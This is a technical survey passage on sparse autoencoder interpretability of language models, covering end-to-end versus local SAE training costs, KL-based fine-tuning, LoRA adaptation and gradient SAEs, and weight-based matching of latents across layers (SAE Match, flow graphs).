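End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training for a single SAE. The gap is wider when training many SAEs, because local training can save computation in ways that a loss on the output doesn't allow. Later methods get much of the same improvement in the model's predictions with less computation. They use the output loss only at the end of training, adapt the model instead of the SAE, or take gradients from the model without inserting the SAE.

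### Where the extra cost comes from

For local training, researchers can run the language model once over a body of text, stopping at the layer they need, then save the activations and train any number of SAEs on them. They can also shuffle the saved activations so that each batch mixes tokens from many unrelated passages rather than neighbouring tokens with similar activations.

Saved activations are not enough to train an SAE with a loss on the model's output, because the later layers have to process the SAE's reconstruction, which changes with every update. The tokens also have to stay in order, because attention in those layers uses the surrounding passage.

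*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that each end-to-end training step needs four times the usual computation: one forward pass through the original model, one through the model with the SAE, and a backward pass that counts as two. For six SAEs at a middle layer, local training would also save a factor of two by stopping the forward pass at that layer and a factor of six by sharing activations among the SAEs. Running the model could therefore take up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$ times as much computation in end-to-end training as in local training.

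That figure is an upper limit. The model's weights stay fixed, so the backward pass only needs gradients for activations, which take about as much work to compute as a forward pass. The backward pass can also stop at the SAE, and the second forward pass can start there. At a middle layer this comes to about $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2$ full forward passes, which lowers the total to 24 times.

### Output training for the last 25 million tokens

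Karvonen keeps local training for most of the run and adds the KL divergence only at the end. In the main comparison, SAEs trained on 475 million tokens with squared error alone, then on 25 million tokens with a mixed loss. Write $E$ for the squared error at the SAE's own layer and $D$ for the KL divergence, both averaged over a batch. The mixed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 (E + \alpha D), \qquad \alpha = \frac{E}{D + 10^{-8}}.$$

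The factor $\alpha$ is recomputed for every batch to make the two terms equal. If $E = 200$ and $D = 0.5$, then $\alpha = 400$ and the loss is 200, the same as the squared error alone. A sparsity penalty tuned for local training therefore keeps its relative weight. The adjustment is useful because the ratio between the two terms varied from 50 to 1,000 across models, layers and ways of scaling the activations.

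The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise $\alpha D$ would simply equal $E$, and the KL divergence would drop out of the loss. With $\alpha$ constant, and ignoring the tiny $10^{-8}$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \Big( \nabla E + \frac{E}{D} \nabla D \Big) = \frac{E}{2}\, \nabla \ln (E D).$$

At each step, cutting the KL divergence by 1 per cent therefore counts as much as cutting the squared error by 1 per cent, however large either loss is.

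Karvonen describes the method of Braun and colleagues as combining KL divergence with squared error, but neither of their losses matches this one. Their purely end-to-end loss has no squared error, and their downstream variant measures it only at later layers. A squared-error term at the SAE's own layer discourages both the shrunken reconstructions they found and the route through $a_3$ in the previous section's example. It also encourages the SAE to keep representing variation like $a_1$, which has no effect on the output.

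The full end-to-end baseline in these experiments also uses the mixed loss, so the experiments don't compare the short fine-tune with KL-only training over a whole run. A smaller test compares the two losses during fine-tuning. KL divergence alone gave almost the same validation loss as the mixed loss, but a much worse squared error. At least in that test, training for accurate activations as well barely affected the quality of the predictions.

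The main experiments used SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and one with 16,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in cross-entropy loss that a locally trained SAE causes. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full mixed-loss training when the SAE kept 40, 80 or 160 latents per token. With only 20, it did worse and had not converged. With 160, training on squared error alone already did about as well as full mixed-loss training, though the fine-tune still improved the result.

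The fine-tuned SAEs took about half as long to train as those that used the mixed loss throughout. If a mixed-loss step takes $c$ times as long as a local step, a run that uses it only for the last 5 per cent of the tokens takes $0.95 + 0.05c$ times as long as local training. Setting this equal to $c/2$ gives $c \approx 2.1$, near the bottom of the range that Braun and colleagues measured. The comparison understates the possible saving, because Karvonen did not stop the model early during local training and gave both methods the same unshuffled data.

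### Effects on other measures

Karvonen also fine-tuned SAEs from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, for 15 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B. Several of the tests involve switching off latents or changing their activations:

- Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off selected latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
- Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off latents for a concept disrupts a classifier for that concept.
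- RAVEL checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's location, while preserving related facts, such as the language its people speak.

Sparse probing, by contrast, tests whether a single latent's activation predicts a known concept.

The results depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE and training | Scores that improved | Scores that worsened |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, short fine-tune | Sparse probing, RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation |
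| TopK, short fine-tune | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | RAVEL, unlearning |

The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning can change the number of active latents (L0), so Karvonen raised or lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.1 per cent at each step to hold L0 steady. Without this adjustment, an SAE might improve its predictions just by using more latents.

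SAEs trained on the mixed loss from the start did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, despite a similar cross-entropy loss.

One possible reason is the lack of shuffling, which Karvonen suggests larger batches might offset. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference to the scores, but larger batches could still have an effect over a full training run, where the large declines appeared.

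### Adapting the model around the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) freeze a trained SAE and adapt the language model to it. They insert the SAE and train small changes to the model's weights, using the KL divergence as the loss. For this they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, so $B$ and $A$ have few entries to train. For a $2{,}000 \times 2{,}000$ matrix, which has 4 million entries, a rank-16 update trains only 64,000.

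The method cut the cross-entropy loss gap by 30 to 55 per cent on the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues varied the SAE's sparsity and width, the model's size, the layer and the rank. The method reached the same loss 3 to 20 times faster than end-to-end SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and 2 to 10 times faster on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

Karvonen compared rank-16 adapters with fine-tuning the SAE, training each on 25 million tokens. Adapters throughout the model did slightly worse than SAE fine-tuning, and adapters placed only after the SAE did much worse. But if the SAE doesn't fix the number of active latents, adapters before it can lower the loss by changing its input so that more latents activate. Using adapters throughout the model is therefore largely limited to TopK SAEs.

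### Whether the latents then describe a different model

As with codebook features, a drawback of adapting the model is that the latents may not describe the original network. How much this matters depends on where the adapters are.

With adapters only after the SAE, the SAE receives the same activations as before, so each latent still responds to the same text and descriptions of what activates it still hold. A latent's effect on the output may change, because the later layers have changed. Adding adapters before the SAE is more effective but makes latents harder to interpret, because it can also change the activations. A description of when a latent is active may then no longer hold for the original model.

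Suppose a model has one direction for "the text is in French" and another for "the text is about Paris", and an SAE has captured only the second. Because the two often occur together in the training text, an adapter could improve the predictions by making later layers raise the probability of French words whenever the Paris latent is active. Switching off that latent would then make French words less likely, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the original model uses the topic to choose the language.

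Chen and colleagues found that adaptation, even to several SAEs at once, did not harm the model's general capabilities. This is reassuring about the adapted model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model computes its answers in the same way as before. A low-rank update doesn't guarantee that either, because low rank limits how many directions the update can change but not how large the change is.

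Fine-tuning the SAE could cause a similar confusion by adding part of the French direction to the Paris latent's decoder column, but the model would be unchanged and the mixture would be visible in the dictionary. An adapter changes the model's weights instead, so the dictionary doesn't show the mixture. A researcher can check for this by switching off the same latent with and without the adapters and comparing the effects.

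The objection is therefore strong if the adapted model is used to explain how the original works, but much weaker if people will use the adapted model itself, with the SAE in place.

### The error that a small correction removes

Fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the model seem to remove much of the same error. Karvonen combined several methods and found that a second one added little to the first. A small linear transformation or MLP after the SAE gave about 60 per cent of the benefit of full fine-tuning, but adding either to an already fine-tuned SAE barely helped.

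Even a rank-2 update to the SAE's own weights gave more than half of the benefit. In the decoder, such an update changes latent $i$'s direction $d_i$ to

$$d_i' = d_i + s_i u + t_i v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the same two vectors for every latent and only the amounts $s_i$ and $t_i$ differ. Two shared directions cannot supply thousands of separate missing features. Much of the correctable error must therefore follow a simple pattern that many latents have in common. These tests used a TopK SAE, so shrinkage from an L1 penalty cannot be the explanation. Karvonen does not identify the pattern.

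Most of the loss gap is of a different kind. A cut of 20 to 50 per cent leaves at least half of it, and full mixed-loss training on the same amount of data did no better at most sparsity levels.

Karvonen concludes that local training learns meaningful features and that its remaining error is easy to correct. The results support the claim about the error better than the claim about the features. If only the decoder changes, every latent is active on the same tokens as before, so better predictions show that the latents' activations together already contained enough information to produce them. This could be true even if individual latents split or absorbed the model's features. In the earlier example from Chanin and colleagues, a small shift shared by many decoder directions would not make the "starts with S" latent fire on "short".

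### Using gradients to choose the latents

Olmo and colleagues had already tried a way to use information about the output without inserting the SAE during training. Their gradient SAE (g-SAE) runs the original model and computes the gradient $g$ of its next-token loss with respect to the activation. The SAE then gives each latent a score,

$$\text{score}_i = z_i \big( 1 + \beta\, |d_i \cdot g| \big),$$

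where $z_i$ is the latent's value before selection, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\beta$ sets the influence of the gradient. It keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores, at their original values $z_i$. Training still minimises the squared error, but only selected latents receive updates, so the dictionary gradually favours directions that affect the output.

In the previous section's example, suppose $a = (3, 1)$ and there is a latent for each coordinate. An ordinary TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps the first latent, although only the second affects the output. If the first token comes next, the gradient is zero for $a_1$ and $-0.269$ for $a_2$. With $\beta = 10$, the g-SAE's scores are 3 and $1 + 10 \times 0.269 = 3.69$, so it keeps the second latent.

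The motivation came from tests in which Olmo and colleagues added random changes to a model's activations. Changes of the same size could differ a thousandfold in their effect on the loss, depending on their direction. The gradient generally predicted the effect better than the size of the change did, especially for small changes and in later layers.

The gains in reconstruction were modest. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs at a given sparsity and increased the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents per token, 34 per cent of their latents were dead, against 43 per cent for TopK and 29 per cent for end-to-end SAEs. (Here a latent counted as dead after five batches without activating.)

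The difference was larger when Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the model's activations to steer its output. With g-SAE latents, the tokens associated with the latent gained on average more than five times as much probability as with TopK latents, and other tokens gained less. Most of the difference arose because fewer g-SAE latents had no effect. Three human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each latent, found g-SAE and TopK latents about equally interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so. But the g-SAE's decoder directions were closer to their nearest neighbours than those of the other SAEs, which may be a sign of more feature splitting.

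Even after training, the method needs a forward and a backward pass each time someone uses the SAE. Olmo and colleagues found no significant computational overhead on GPT-2 models, but they warn that a gradient describes only small changes and may miss the effect of larger ones.

Another problem is that the gradient depends on which token actually comes next. In the example with $\beta = 5$, the second latent scores 2.35 if the first token comes next and 4.66 if the second does, while the first latent always scores 3. So the same activation would get a different description depending on a token that comes after the model's input. The choice of latents can therefore carry information about the right answer, which complicates comparisons of loss.

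The same caution applies to *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses gradients to choose a layer for each token and trains one TopK SAE on the chosen activations from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active latents, inserting the reconstructions lowered the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reduction to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, the comparison with the original model's loss is unfair because the choice of layer depends on the next token, which that model cannot see, even though, as they point out, the activation itself depends only on earlier text. Choosing the layer from the model's own most likely next token would avoid this.

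### Use in released collections

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025, does include an end-to-end stage, though only for some of its SAEs. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain that they first trained JumpReLU SAEs on squared error and then fine-tuned "a select few" with

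$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{E + \alpha \beta D}{1 + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ again makes the two terms equal and $\beta$ is now the weight of the KL term relative to the squared error. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's loss, and $\beta = 3$ gives the KL divergence three quarters of the weight.

The aim was to learn latents that matter to the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues do not report whether the stage achieved this, how much it reduced the loss gap, or which SAEs received it. The model card for one of the sets, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists no separate end-to-end version either. The release shows that the method is practical on newer models but adds no evidence about its benefits. Other recent work, such as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), uses the KL divergence to evaluate features after training (see "Learning features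 for several layers together").

Even a short stage of output training can take a lot of compute when there are many SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs layer by layer for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and Alibaba Cloud gives its training data as 0.5 billion tokens. One run of a model over that many tokens can supply activations for every layer, but each SAE needs its own output training. For a model with 30 layers and one SAE at each, fine-tuning every SAE on 25 million tokens, or 5 per cent of the training data, would take as much compute as running the model on about 1.5 billion tokens, if each step takes the equivalent of two forward passes on average. Sharing the original model's forward pass among the SAEs would roughly halve that, but it would still exceed the compute needed to collect activations for local training.

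## Matching the features of separately trained layers by their weights

Neither local nor end-to-end training links the latents of different layers, so researchers have to match them afterwards. SAE Match, a method by Balagansky and colleagues, does this using only the autoencoders' weights, without any text or further runs of the language model.

### Matching as an assignment problem

SAE Match treats the dictionaries of two layers as the same list in different orders. Let $d_i^A$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer $A$. A permutation $\pi$ pairs it with latent $\pi(i)$ at layer $B$ and uses each latent at $B$ exactly once. For the decoder weights, the method looks for the permutation that minimises

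$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert d_i^A \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert d_i^B \rVert_2^2 - 2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B.$$

The first two sums on the right are the same for every permutation, so the best permutation maximizes the sum of the inner products. If the columns have length one, the inner products are cosine similarities.

This is a linear assignment problem. There are $m!$ ways to permute $m$ latents, far too many to list for an SAE with 16,000 latents, but an assignment solver can find the best permutation without listing them all. When two latents have the same best partner, the solver chooses the arrangement that loses the least similarity across all pairs. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard solver, finds the exact solution in a number of steps that grows roughly as $m^3$.

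Suppose three latents at layer $A$ have these similarities to three latents at layer $B$:

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $A_2$ | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $A_3$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest number in each row, which sends both $A_1$ and $A_2$ to $B_1$ and leaves $B_2$ unused. A one-to-one assignment has to move one of them to $B_2$. Moving $A_1$ lowers the total by 0.1 and moving $A_2$ lowers it by 0.65, so the solver matches $A_1$ to $B_2$ and $A_2$ to $B_1$. The total is $0.8 + 0.85 + 0.7 = 2.35$, compared with 1.8 for pairing latents that have the same index.

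The correct matching depends on the model. If layer $B$ merges the features of $A_1$ and $A_2$ into one, the nearest-neighbour matches are correct and the pair $A_1$–$B_2$ is misleading.

The solver also pairs every latent, even when no good match exists. If $A_3$ had a similarity of 0.1 to all three latents at layer $B$, it would still be paired with $B_3$. A researcher therefore has to check the similarity of each pair. Checking that assignments based on encoder weights and on decoder weights agree is not enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the two can agree on most latents even when far fewer are strongly aligned.

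In practice, it may be uncommon for several latents to have the same best match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two matching rules on SAEs trained on similar activations, and the two sets of matched latents shared 97.8 per cent of their combined members. SAEs at different layers are less likely to learn the same dictionary, so the choice of rule could matter more there.

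### Folding the thresholds into the weights

The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so latent $i$ is active only when its value exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Parameter folding moves these thresholds into the weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = \mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\, W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}} / \theta, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\, \mathrm{diag}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = 1.$$

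The SAE's output stays the same. If latent $i$ had the value $u_i$ before thresholding, it now has $u_i/\theta_i$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $u_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$. An active latent then contributes $(u_i/\theta_i)(\theta_i d_i) = u_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, as before. In the JumpReLU example from the first section, the active latent had value 5.4, threshold 5 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. After folding, it has value 1.08 and direction $(3, 4)$, and its contribution is still $(3.24, 4.32)$.

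Folding is used because activation norms differ greatly between layers. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that raw norms can vary over several orders of magnitude, so its developers scaled the activations to a standard size for training and rescaled the SAE's parameters afterwards. Balagansky and colleagues found that the decoder columns have similar lengths at different layers, while the average threshold rises with the norm of the activations. Folding includes this increase in the lengths of the decoder columns.

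Folding the thresholds into the weights matters when a latent's activation at one layer is used to reconstruct the next. Suppose activations double in size between two layers, and two matched latents have thresholds of 5 and 10. If the first latent's activation is 15, the second layer's original decoder would write 15 units along the matched direction, although the feature should now have a strength of about 30. With folded weights, the activation is $15/5 = 3$, and the next decoder writes $3 \times 10 = 30$ units.

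The growth matters less for finding the pairs. With decoder columns of length one, folded matching maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i^A\, \theta_{\pi(i)}^B \cos\big(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\big).$$

Doubling every threshold at layer $B$ doubles this sum for every permutation, so the best permutation stays the same. Only differences between thresholds within a layer can change the decoder match. In the three-by-three example, suppose that $A_1$ and $B_1$ have threshold 4 and the other latents have threshold 1. Pairing $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_2$ now scores $14.4 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 15.3$, against 7.3 for the earlier solution. $A_1$ is now matched to its most similar latent, but $A_2$ is matched to one with a similarity of only 0.2.

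A later test is consistent with this. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched SAEs at layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Folding helped when they used the matches to reconstruct activations. It had almost no effect on finding the permutation unless they included the encoder biases in the comparison. SAE Match includes those biases, and folding divides them by the thresholds. This reduces their influence relative to the decoder weights, which may explain some of the benefit reported for SAE Match.

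### Results on Gemma 2

The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with about 16,000 latents at each of its 26 layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents using both their encoder and decoder weights. Judged by how often paired latents were active together, the decoder weights alone worked about as well between layers 19 and 20, but the encoder weights alone worked poorly.

Folded matching gave smaller squared distances than unfolded matching. This was largely guaranteed, because both distances were measured on folded weights, and folded matching minimises that distance. How often paired latents were active together is a more informative measure, and it also improved with folding.

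The other uses text descriptions of the latents, which GPT-4o wrote for Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents. An external language model read the descriptions of each matched pair and labelled them "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, covering 100 paths of matched latents over 16 layers. Folded matching received more favourable labels than unfolded matching. Pairs with smaller distances were also more likely to have similar descriptions, so the distance partly indicates which pairs to trust. But the typical distance varies between layers, so no single cut-off would suit them all.

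Before about layer 10, almost no pairs were judged "same". Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the average number of active latents per token (L0). The SAEs at layers 2 and 3, for example, have L0 values of 141 and 59, so they divide up the activations differently. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched latents explained much more of the variance in the next layer's activations.

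L0 can't fully explain why matching works worse in the early layers. From layer 5 to layer 9, the original SAEs have L0 values of 68 to 73, about as steady as those from layer 19 to layer 22, where matching works much better. Paired latents in the early layers also tended to be active together more often than expected from the verdicts. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to compare from short descriptions.

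They also tested whether matched latents could stand in for a whole layer of the model. The procedure encodes the activations at layer $t$, reorders the latents with the permutation matrix $P$, and decodes them with the next layer's SAE:

$$\hat a^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)} P z^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}.$$

The model then continues from $\hat a^{(t+1)}$ without running the layer in between. Skipping a layer this way raised the cross-entropy loss only slightly from about layer 10 onwards. The increase was smallest on web text, and it was larger at the last layer on code.

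A simpler baseline did at least as well without any matching, by decoding $z^{(t)}$ with layer $t$'s own SAE and using the result as the next layer's activations. Folded matching did worse than this baseline in early layers and caught up only in later ones. Matching also gave a higher loss than the baseline in a separate test at layers 20 and 21, which used SAEs with five different L0 values. The small loss from skipping a layer therefore shows mainly that neighbouring activations are similar, as expected from the running sum in the residual stream. It is still some evidence that the matched pairs are meaningful, because a random permutation would scramble the reconstruction.

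In the test with five L0 values, the matched latents explained the most variance at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active latents, the SAEs reconstruct poorly. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that with more than 100 active latents, the extra ones are harder to match and add noise.

### Flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues drop the one-to-one requirement. For each latent, they find the most similar decoder direction in another SAE, measured by cosine similarity, so several latents can share a match. In their test at layers 14 and 15, this method explained more variance than the permutations did.

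They also look beyond the residual stream. A latent at the output of a layer could come from the residual stream that entered the layer, from the MLP or from the attention block. The method finds the best match in an SAE trained at each of these places and uses the similarities to guess the latent's origin:

| Similarity to the incoming residual stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
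|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried over and changed in this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by cosine similarity |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph, which traces a latent back towards the start of the model. Matching forwards shows whether a latent persists or vanishes. The labels depend on the boundary between high and low similarity, which differs for each layer. In a graph for particle physics, a latent at layer 7 has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent and 0.3 to its best match in the previous layer. Laptev and colleagues call it a changed feature, though these numbers would fit a new feature just as well.

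To check where latents came from, they recorded which of a latent's matches were active on the same token, using web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. The similarities differed depending on which matches were active. But the most common result in Gemma 2 was that none of the three matches was active, which may reflect chance activations or wrong matches. After layer 18, fewer latents seemed to come from the MLP alone and more from the previous layer alone.

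A more direct test removed a matched latent's contribution from the model and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so ranking by similarity captures some causal information, though it also misses a lot. Switching off the later latent usually required removing all its active matches, and even with no active match left, it was in many cases about as likely to stay on as to switch off.

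### Steering with matched latents

A researcher can use a flow graph to find related directions to try adding or removing at other layers, and so steer the model with several small changes instead of one large one.

To suppress scientific topics, Laptev and colleagues started with ten latents, mostly from layers 18 to 24, and used flow graphs to find related ones. The model continued a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini scored the text for scientific content and coherence. At a given level of coherence, changing the larger set suppressed the topic better than changing the original ten, and the result depended less on the exact strength of the change. Changing latents at all layers up to a chosen one also worked better than changing those at a single layer.

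Adding a topic, such as weddings or religion, gave more mixed results. Acting on several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

These experiments show that steering at several layers can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from the matching. Laptev and colleagues read the descriptions in each graph and kept the latents that seemed relevant. A person searching Neuronpedia for physics latents at every layer might have found an equally good set. Comparing steering with the two sets would show how much the matching adds.

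### Chaining matches over several layers

To connect distant layers, a researcher can match them directly or combine the matches between neighbours. If $P^{(A \to B)}$ and $P^{(B \to C)}$ are the permutations for two steps, then

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)} P^{(A \to B)}.$$

Combining the steps avoids solving a new assignment problem for every pair of layers. But after a wrong match, the next step starts from the wrong latent, so the path returns to the right one only by luck. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that the whole path is right is 59 per cent after five steps and 35 per cent after ten.

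Balagansky and colleagues found that, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2, the descriptions of directly matched latents stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. Combined matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but became worse than direct matches for more distant layers.

Laptev and colleagues argue for short steps because meanings change too much for direct matching over long distances. An independent comparison mostly points the other way. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, tested both methods on 100 latents per setting, and a language model judged whether the matched latents had similar descriptions. The table gives the percentage judged similar:

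| Model and layers | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, combined | Nearest neighbour, direct | Nearest neighbour, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 55.6 | – | 66.2 | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 17.2 | – | 20.4 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

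Direct matching did better in all but one of these comparisons, and with 100 latents the exception could be due to chance. The decline in GPT-2 is roughly what compounding errors would produce. If nearest-neighbour matching were right 66.2 per cent of the time at each of the six steps from layer 5 to layer 11, about 8 per cent of the paths would be right at every step, close to the 7.8 per cent in the table. The same calculation for SAE Match gives 3 per cent, below the 6.8 per cent that Cao and colleagues found.

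The Gemma figures come from a harder test, because those SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. An MLP's output contains only what that block adds, so there is less reason to expect a feature to reappear from one layer to the next. Cao and colleagues were also comparing these methods with their own, which uses optimal transport and scored higher in every setting ("Deciding whether two latents are the same feature").

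### Where the assumptions fail

A permutation needs two dictionaries of the same size. This is a minor restriction, since an assignment solver can handle a rectangular table and leave some latents of the larger dictionary unmatched. Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't need equal sizes.

One-to-one correspondence is a stronger assumption, and Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't fit it. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the activations of GPT-2 small latents over 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a latent in the next layer. By this strict standard, more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the next, and in later layers about 80 per cent had none. In Gemma 2, by contrast, matching improved with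 depth, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for other models or measures.

Some of these latents combine. In one case, a layer 1 latent for the word "Life" was active almost whenever either of two layer 0 latents was. One covered organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". A one-to-one match can pair only one of the two with the "Life" latent and has to pair the other with a different latent, as the solver did with $A_1$. Methods that learn a shared set of latents for several layers avoid the pairing step ("Learning features for several layers together").

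Comparing weights also assumes that a direction means the same thing at both layers. The residual stream partly supports this assumption because anything a block doesn't change keeps its direction. But a layer could also read a feature from one direction, write it to another and cancel the original. The two decoder directions might then have a similarity of zero even though they represent the same feature. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the organisation of the stream may drift over several layers, and they dropped decoder similarity after unpromising early results.

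Their check on vanished latents has a related weakness. They looked for a missing latent's direction in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no evidence of it, which suggests that the feature was gone. But they looked only along the old direction, so they would have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

Similar directions are not enough to establish a match either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) finds many strong causal links between latents with dissimilar directions ("Deciding whether two latents are the same feature").

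The evaluations also rely on text descriptions, which can be wrong. Balcells and colleagues followed a latent for panic through the first six layers of GPT-2 small, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step. GPT-3.5 described it as "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and as words for "a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. A language model given only those two descriptions could easily rate a good match as doubtful. Vague descriptions cause the opposite error, because two unrelated latents both described as "technical terms" will look the same.

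## Deciding whether two latents are the same feature

Any matching method needs a rule for when two latents count as the same feature. SAE Match compares their weights, but a researcher could also compare the text that activates them or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues define all three comparisons in a common form and work out how they relate.

### Three similarities

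Take latent $j$ from one SAE and latent $k$ from another, both trained at the same place in the same model. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their decoder directions, which have length one:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k.$$

Activation similarity measures how much the latents are active together on a body of text:

$$s_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

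Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The result is 0 if the latents are never active on the same token, and 1 if their activations always have the same ratio. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't subtract each latent's average activation. Two unrelated latents that are each on for a quarter of tokens, at constant strength, have a correlation of 0 but an activation similarity of 0.25.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when each latent's contribution is missing. Let $G(a)$ be the logits that the later layers compute from the activation $a$. Then

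$$e_j = G(a - z_j d_j) - G(a), \qquad s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}.$$

The similarity between two latents' effects ranges from −1 for opposite effects to 1 for effects that are always in the same proportion. It takes the most compute of the three measures because the later layers have to run again for each latent on every token where it is active. Activation similarity requires one run of the model over the text, and decoder similarity can be computed without any text.

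A latent's encoder weights control when it activates, and its decoder weights control what it adds to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore identifies each latent by both, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) uses both to match latents between training runs. How similarly two latents activate depends on their encoder weights, the text and, in a TopK SAE, the competing latents.

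### A complete disagreement

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity place no limits on each other, even when the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. In a made-up example that an ordinary ReLU encoder can produce, a word has direction $g$ and strength $v$ between 0 and 10. A perpendicular direction $u$ has strength $c = 1$ in computer code and $c = 0$ in prose, so the activation is $a = v g + c u$. An SAE could have one latent for $u$ and two for the word:

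$$z_{\text{prose}} = \max(0,\, v - 10c), \qquad z_{\text{code}} = \max(0,\, v + 10c - 10).$$

Both word latents have decoder direction $g$, so their decoder similarity is 1. But one is active only in prose and the other only in code, so their activation similarity is 0. If one dictionary contains the prose latent and another the code latent, a method based on decoder weights will pair them as a perfect match.

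The opposite can happen if two perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ always occur together at equal strength. If an SAE has a latent for each direction, the two latents have decoder similarity 0 and activation similarity 1. Training would usually discourage this, for the same reason that it causes absorption, so the proof shows only that this is possible.

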